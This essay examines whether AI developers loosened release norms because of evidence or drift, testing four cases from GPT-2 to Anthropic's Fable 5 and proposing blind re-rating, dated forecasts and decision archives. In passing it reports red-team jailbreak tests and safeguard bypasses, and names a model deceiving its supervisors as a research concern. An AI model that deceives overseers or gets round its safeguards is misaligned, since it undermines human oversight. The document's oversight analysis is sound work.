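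Conditions set in advance are useful because a developer can't tailor them to a result it doesn't have yet. But a vague condition, such as "good enough safeguards", fits almost any result. A developer that set no conditions may still have learned something, since research often turns up things nobody thought to ask about.

The second test works only if the old criteria were precise enough for someone else to apply. The criteria may also have been bad. For example, a rule against releasing any model that can write a coherent page would now forbid every chatbot. A developer that fails this test should therefore explain separately why it changed the criteria, and it may have good reasons.

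The third test is harder to pass with words alone, because tightening costs money. But caution can take several forms. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed its concern about Astra the day after concluding that the model might be Critical, and slowed its work on it. Four weeks later OpenAI released Astra with much stronger protections. OpenAI's caution would seem to have disappeared within a month if measured by delay, but to have increased if measured by safeguards. A developer can also pass this test too easily by not looking for bad news.

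The fourth test compares what a developer studied with what it relaxed. This comparison is a little unfair to open-weight releases, which relax the developer's control over every danger at once. It can also be too strict, because some evidence about one danger applies to others. For example, platforms that get better at spotting fake accounts are better protected against both spam and propaganda.

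The fifth test is meant to catch changes like the eight releases of 5 points each, where nobody approves the total. It concerns something that didn't happen, so the answer usually has to come from an experiment. People may also reject a large change just because it is large, and they may already be used to it by the time anyone asks them.

The sixth test looks easiest because release dates are public, but competition makes it the least reliable of the six.

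### Verdicts on four cases

A case in this table passes if its result is what we would expect from justified updating. A failure doesn't prove that the baseline shifted, because commercial pressure or a deliberate change of aims could also cause one.

| Test | Open release of GPT-2-level text generators | OpenAI's removal of persuasion | gpt-oss | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
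| 1. Conditions in advance | Mixed | Fails | Passes | Passes, without a pass mark |
| 2. Old criteria, new verdict | Mixed | Fails | Mixed | Passes |
| 3. Caution rises with bad evidence | Mixed | Fails | Cannot be decided | Passes |
| 4. Stays within the danger studied | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 5. Whole change acceptable at once | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided |
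| 6. Follows evidence, not rivals | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided | Cannot be decided |

### GPT-2 and similar text generators

In February 2019 OpenAI set no conditions for releasing the full GPT-2. In May it listed the factors it was weighing, without saying how much of each would be enough. In August it came closer to setting a condition, writing that it planned to release the full model within a few months but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. Neither did. The first test gives a mixed result because OpenAI had named what could change its plan but had not said how bad the findings or the misuse would have to be.

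By November, the May factors mostly favoured release. Other groups had reproduced the model, OpenAI had seen little misuse and people had found good uses for it. But replication by others was one of the factors, so part of the baseline was bound to shift as other groups caught up. The original fear was that the model could produce deceptive text cheaply, and that hadn't changed, because it was the same model. The second result is mixed too.

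OpenAI cited the Cornell surveys both as a reason for caution and as a reason to release GPT-2. In August it reported that 72 percent of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles. It wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. In November OpenAI wrote that it was "more inclined to release" the full model because readers had found its output only slightly more credible than the smaller model's.

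Both reactions are reasonable, but the comparison had moved from the New York Times to a model that OpenAI had published less than three months earlier. Without the August release, OpenAI would have had to compare the full model with the 355-million-parameter version. The increase on the 10-point scale would then have been 0.84 points, a gap OpenAI described as significant, instead of 0.19. This is a small, well-documented case of a moving baseline. It does not show that the release was wrong, because OpenAI had other evidence, including the lack of misuse. On the third test, OpenAI became more cautious in what it wrote and held back the full model until November, but it did not change its plan.

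GPT-2's staged release narrowly passes the fourth test. OpenAI feared that people would misuse generated text, and it and its partners studied propaganda, detection and discussions of spam before it relaxed its restrictions. They did little work on impersonation. This result applies only to models about as capable as GPT-2.

### Persuasion

OpenAI did not signal the removal in its 2023 framework. In the section defining the categories, it wrote that the list would probably need to grow and gave no condition for dropping an entry. In February 2025, two months before the removal, it announced that it was working on a revision with refined thresholds.

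The 2023 framework is specific enough for the second test. It graded persuasion on this scale:

| Level | What the model's content can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper |
| High | Persuade about as well as someone who can bring about change across a whole country |
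| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

GPT-4o was at the bottom of the medium risk level for persuasion, which the old rule allowed, so the rule was not blocking anything in April 2025. But it would have kept OpenAI testing, and it might matter by now because models have since out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations. It is hard to say whether that amounts to high risk, since no ordinary experiment can measure whether a chatbot persuades like a national leader. OpenAI would have kept the persuasion category under its old criteria and removed it only under the new ones.

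OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion appears in the new framework but not in the announcement. OpenAI wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, that persuasion does not fit, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. But the definition had barely changed. The main difference was that harm to "many individuals" in 2023 became harm to thousands of people in 2025. The 2023 version tracked persuasion because a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI could fairly argue that it was correcting an inconsistency. That would be a change in the framework's purpose, and it would not require new evidence about how dangerous persuasion is.

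The failure on the third test is the most debatable. By April 2025 researchers had found GPT-3's propaganda nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, yet OpenAI reduced its formal caution. But most of the covert campaigns that developers caught were reaching few people. OpenAI could have cited this as a reason to relax, but its explanation in the framework doesn't mention it. The framework also provides for a review of the categories when OpenAI learns significant new information, so outsiders could ask whether the later experiments on persuasion led to a review.

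The removal also affected more than politics, the main subject of OpenAI's explanation. In 2023 the persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering. Parts of these survive in the 2025 framework as research topics, such as a model that deceives its supervisors or tricks people while carrying out an attack by itself. A human scammer who uses a model to write better phishing messages fits neither description well. The case therefore fails the fourth test on a fairly important point, because phishing is the 2019 fear that has most clearly come true.

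### gpt-oss

OpenAI wrote the main condition for gpt-oss about four months before the release. Under its April 2025 framework, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, which should account for fine-tuning by attackers. A model rated High would have needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. This is enough to pass the first test, although OpenAI did not publish the exact scores that would have meant a High rating.

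OpenAI asked two questions about gpt-oss, and only the one about the High threshold applies an old criterion unchanged. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal safety group concluded that the model stayed below that threshold. The release passes the second test by the criteria of April 2025.

The release of gpt-oss does not pass by the criteria of February 2019. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights then because the model could produce deceptive text at scale, and gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, can do that far better. OpenAI could have argued that this danger had since proved smaller than it feared, but Wallace and colleagues ran their worst-case tests only on biology and cybersecurity, while the release gave up control over every use of the model, including propaganda. For the same reason, the case fails the fourth test.

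We can't tell whether a result above OpenAI's threshold would have stopped the gpt-oss release, because OpenAI reported none. Its handling of Astra a year later suggests that it reacts to such results, but Astra was a hosted model, so OpenAI could keep adjusting the safeguards after launch. With gpt-oss, it would have had to cancel or redesign the release.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's release of a Mythos-level model does best of the four cases on the tests, although it at first looks like the quickest retreat. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

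In April, Anthropic required only progress on safeguards before a wide release. In June, it recalled a stricter condition, that safeguards be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". If Anthropic had misremembered in its own favour, it would more likely have recalled a looser condition. But it still had not set a threshold, and Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were now good enough.

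The new decision also follows from the old criteria. The protection around the public version, Fable 5, had changed. Anthropic did not decide that the underlying model was less dangerous than it had thought, and it kept Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, restricted. In a test by one outside partner, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress with longer attacks, which are a harder test.

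Anthropic became more cautious about biology while it relaxed access. It had used unpublished data from a gene therapy company to test how well its models could predict the effect of genetic changes on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The skill helps researchers design gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic stopped Fable 5 from answering most biology and chemistry questions. This is the clearest example in the four cases of a worrying test result making a developer more cautious.

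Anthropic also wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. The rush meant that more of its users' requests were blocked, but that is safer than skipping tests. Release restrictions did not loosen further over the summer either. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

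These passes show that Anthropic had the right kind of reasons, but not that its safeguards were strong enough. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of them within days.

### Why nobody can yet decide the last two tests

Nobody appears to have asked the people who held the old standard whether they would accept the whole change in any of the four cases. The closest case is the removal of persuasion, which OpenAI announced in one step with its other revisions. Fortune found experts divided over the package. For GPT-2, many critics would have accepted full release in February 2019 and OpenAI would not, but they started from different standards.

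Fable 5 also came in a single step, so small steps alone can't explain that decision, though people's tolerance might already have drifted before April 2026. The change is largest for gpt-oss, because it came after six years of open releases by other companies. A researcher would have to describe all of that change to people who still think as OpenAI did in 2019, and such people may be hard to find.

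Timing is hard to use as a test because evidence and rivals' releases tend to arrive together. OpenAI announced its plan for an open model ten weeks after DeepSeek-R1 came out, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI released strong open models while OpenAI was preparing its own. Fable 5 came after months of work on safeguards, but also after the release of GPT-5.5, a close competitor to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-2 after nine months of study, during which others had copied it. In the case of persuasion, neither a rival's release nor a new finding stands out as the trigger.

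A rival's release at once puts commercial pressure on other developers, makes a strong model seem more normal, and creates real evidence, because everyone can see how people misuse the rival's model. A developer that relaxes its own release norms a month later may be responding to any of these. Developers also run most of their safety tests shortly before they release, so evidence will nearly always come just before a relaxation, even if a competitor's launch set the timetable.

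Researchers could partly address this problem by looking for cases where competitive pressure and evidence about misuse did not arrive together. A rival might announce a model without giving anyone access, which adds pressure but little evidence. A university group with no product to sell might see the evidence without facing the pressure. The dates of internal decisions would also help, since a company may have made its decision months before the tests it later cited.

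### Several explanations for one change

More than one explanation can be true of the same release. Suppose a developer will publish a model only if it puts the chance of serious misuse at 5 percent or less, and its estimate is 10 percent. A study then lowers the estimate to 7 percent. The staff have also got used to stronger models and now accept 8 percent, though nobody argued for the higher limit. The developer publishes, but neither learning nor drift alone would have led it to do so, because 7 percent is above the old limit and 10 percent is above the new one. A competitor's launch may also have determined the month of release.

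A developer can show that it learned something without showing that it learned enough to justify changing its release practices. To judge that, we need to know its estimate of the risk and, separately, how much risk it will accept, each at several dates, but public statements rarely give either.

### Blind re-rating

One way to test whether a standard has moved is to have people judge old and new cases by the same criteria without knowing which is which. *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, by Jones, Wheadon and colleagues, did this for the exam that English pupils take at about 18. It used comparative judgement, in which experts repeatedly decide which of two pieces of work is better, and their combined decisions place all the work on one scale. The 66 papers came from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, and the researchers put them all into the same format so that the year was not obvious, as Jones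 explained in an article by Scott. According to Linford, writing in the newspaper Schools Week, a modern B was worth only an E in the 1960s, but there was no evidence of a decline since the 1990s.

Medicine has similar studies. Pathologists give prostate tissue a Gleason score according to how abnormal it looks under the microscope. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* reviews four studies of whether this scoring has drifted. In one, a specialist re-read biopsies from 1990–1992 about a decade later and reclassified 171 of the 454 that had originally scored 6. The tissue was the same, so the scores changed because it was read differently. That change may not all be drift, since nobody recorded how expert the original readers were. The review also rated two of the four studies as having a high risk of bias.

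Researchers have published fixed criteria for grading AI companies' safety policies. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators, each criterion graded from A to F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave reasons for each score. Researchers could remove the names and dates from successive versions of one company's framework and grade them with either set of criteria. That would show whether the written standard had slipped, but not whether the company followed it.

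Developers also use blind comparison to measure ability. In one such test, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from the company's older Opus models about 80 percent of the time. The same method could measure caution. Researchers would write short, standardized descriptions of models from GPT-2 to Fable 5, covering each model's abilities, its developer's testing and its safeguards, but omitting its name and date. Experienced reviewers would then decide who should get access to each model. A random half of them would also learn which similar models were already public. If that information made them much more lenient, the difference between the two groups would show how much reviewers' decisions depend on what has already been released.

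The blinding would be imperfect. An expert who reads that a model writes about fires burning under water will guess that it dates from 2019. Reviewers also know what happened over the last seven years, so researchers would need to include some invented models whose outcome nobody knows.

### Dated forecasts

Forecasts would separate how dangerous a developer thinks a model is from how much danger it will accept. Before a release, the developer would publish its estimate of the chance that a specified harm will occur by a specified date, and someone else would later check whether it did. Wider access reflects learning if the forecasts have fallen and proved accurate, but a greater tolerance for danger if they have stayed the same.

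OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework to forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare. Nobody can score such forecasts unless they include dates. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues predicted that someone would eventually build a public interface for producing synthetic text at scale. They called this a substantial threat but wrote that its timing was hard to predict. OpenAI opened such an interface for GPT-3 the next year, though not to everyone at first. The prediction was good, but we can't say how good because it gave no date and didn't define the harm.

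The Brier score, a standard way to score forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the harm occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of ten releases a 20 percent chance of causing a specified harm, and a relaxed one gives each 2 percent.

| Releases that caused the harm | Cautious forecaster's score | Relaxed forecaster's score |
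|---|---|---|
| None of 10 | 0.040 | 0.0004 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.160 | 0.192 |

If one of the ten releases proves harmful, the two forecasters score almost the same, and if two do, their order reverses. Ten releases are therefore too few to show who understands the danger better, and catastrophes will, one hopes, always be too rare for such a test. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent events would be more useful, such as how soon someone will find a universal jailbreak or how long an open-weight model will take to match a restricted one. Forecasters should also state which safeguards they assume, because a warning can lead a developer to take precautions that prevent the harm.

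### Archives of release decisions

All these methods depend on old material. Jones, Foster and Hunter (2022), in *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts*, note that studies of exam standards are short of graded scripts from earlier years. AI research sometimes has the same problem. Anyone can still download and test GPT-2, but outsiders can retest a hosted model only if its developer keeps it running.

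Documents are better preserved. The AGORA collection of AI policy texts holds a copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework that still lists persuasion as a tracked category, so readers don't have to rely on the company's own website. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) is a dated snapshot with a cryptographic hash to guard against later changes, but ConductAtlas began tracking that document only in July 2026. When OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra in September, it put the new results in an appendix to the system card. If developers always kept the old results beside the new ones, outsiders could tell an improved model from an easier test.

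These archives preserve what a company published, but the second and sixth tests also require a record of what it considered at the time. A useful record would contain the options, criteria, test results, forecasts, any dissent and the rival models the company had in mind, all dated before the release. OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to document the reports its safety group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning, and it lets employees ask for a summary. If it deposited those records with an outside body, to be opened after a few years with dangerous details removed, researchers could check whether it had acted on the reasons it gave in public.
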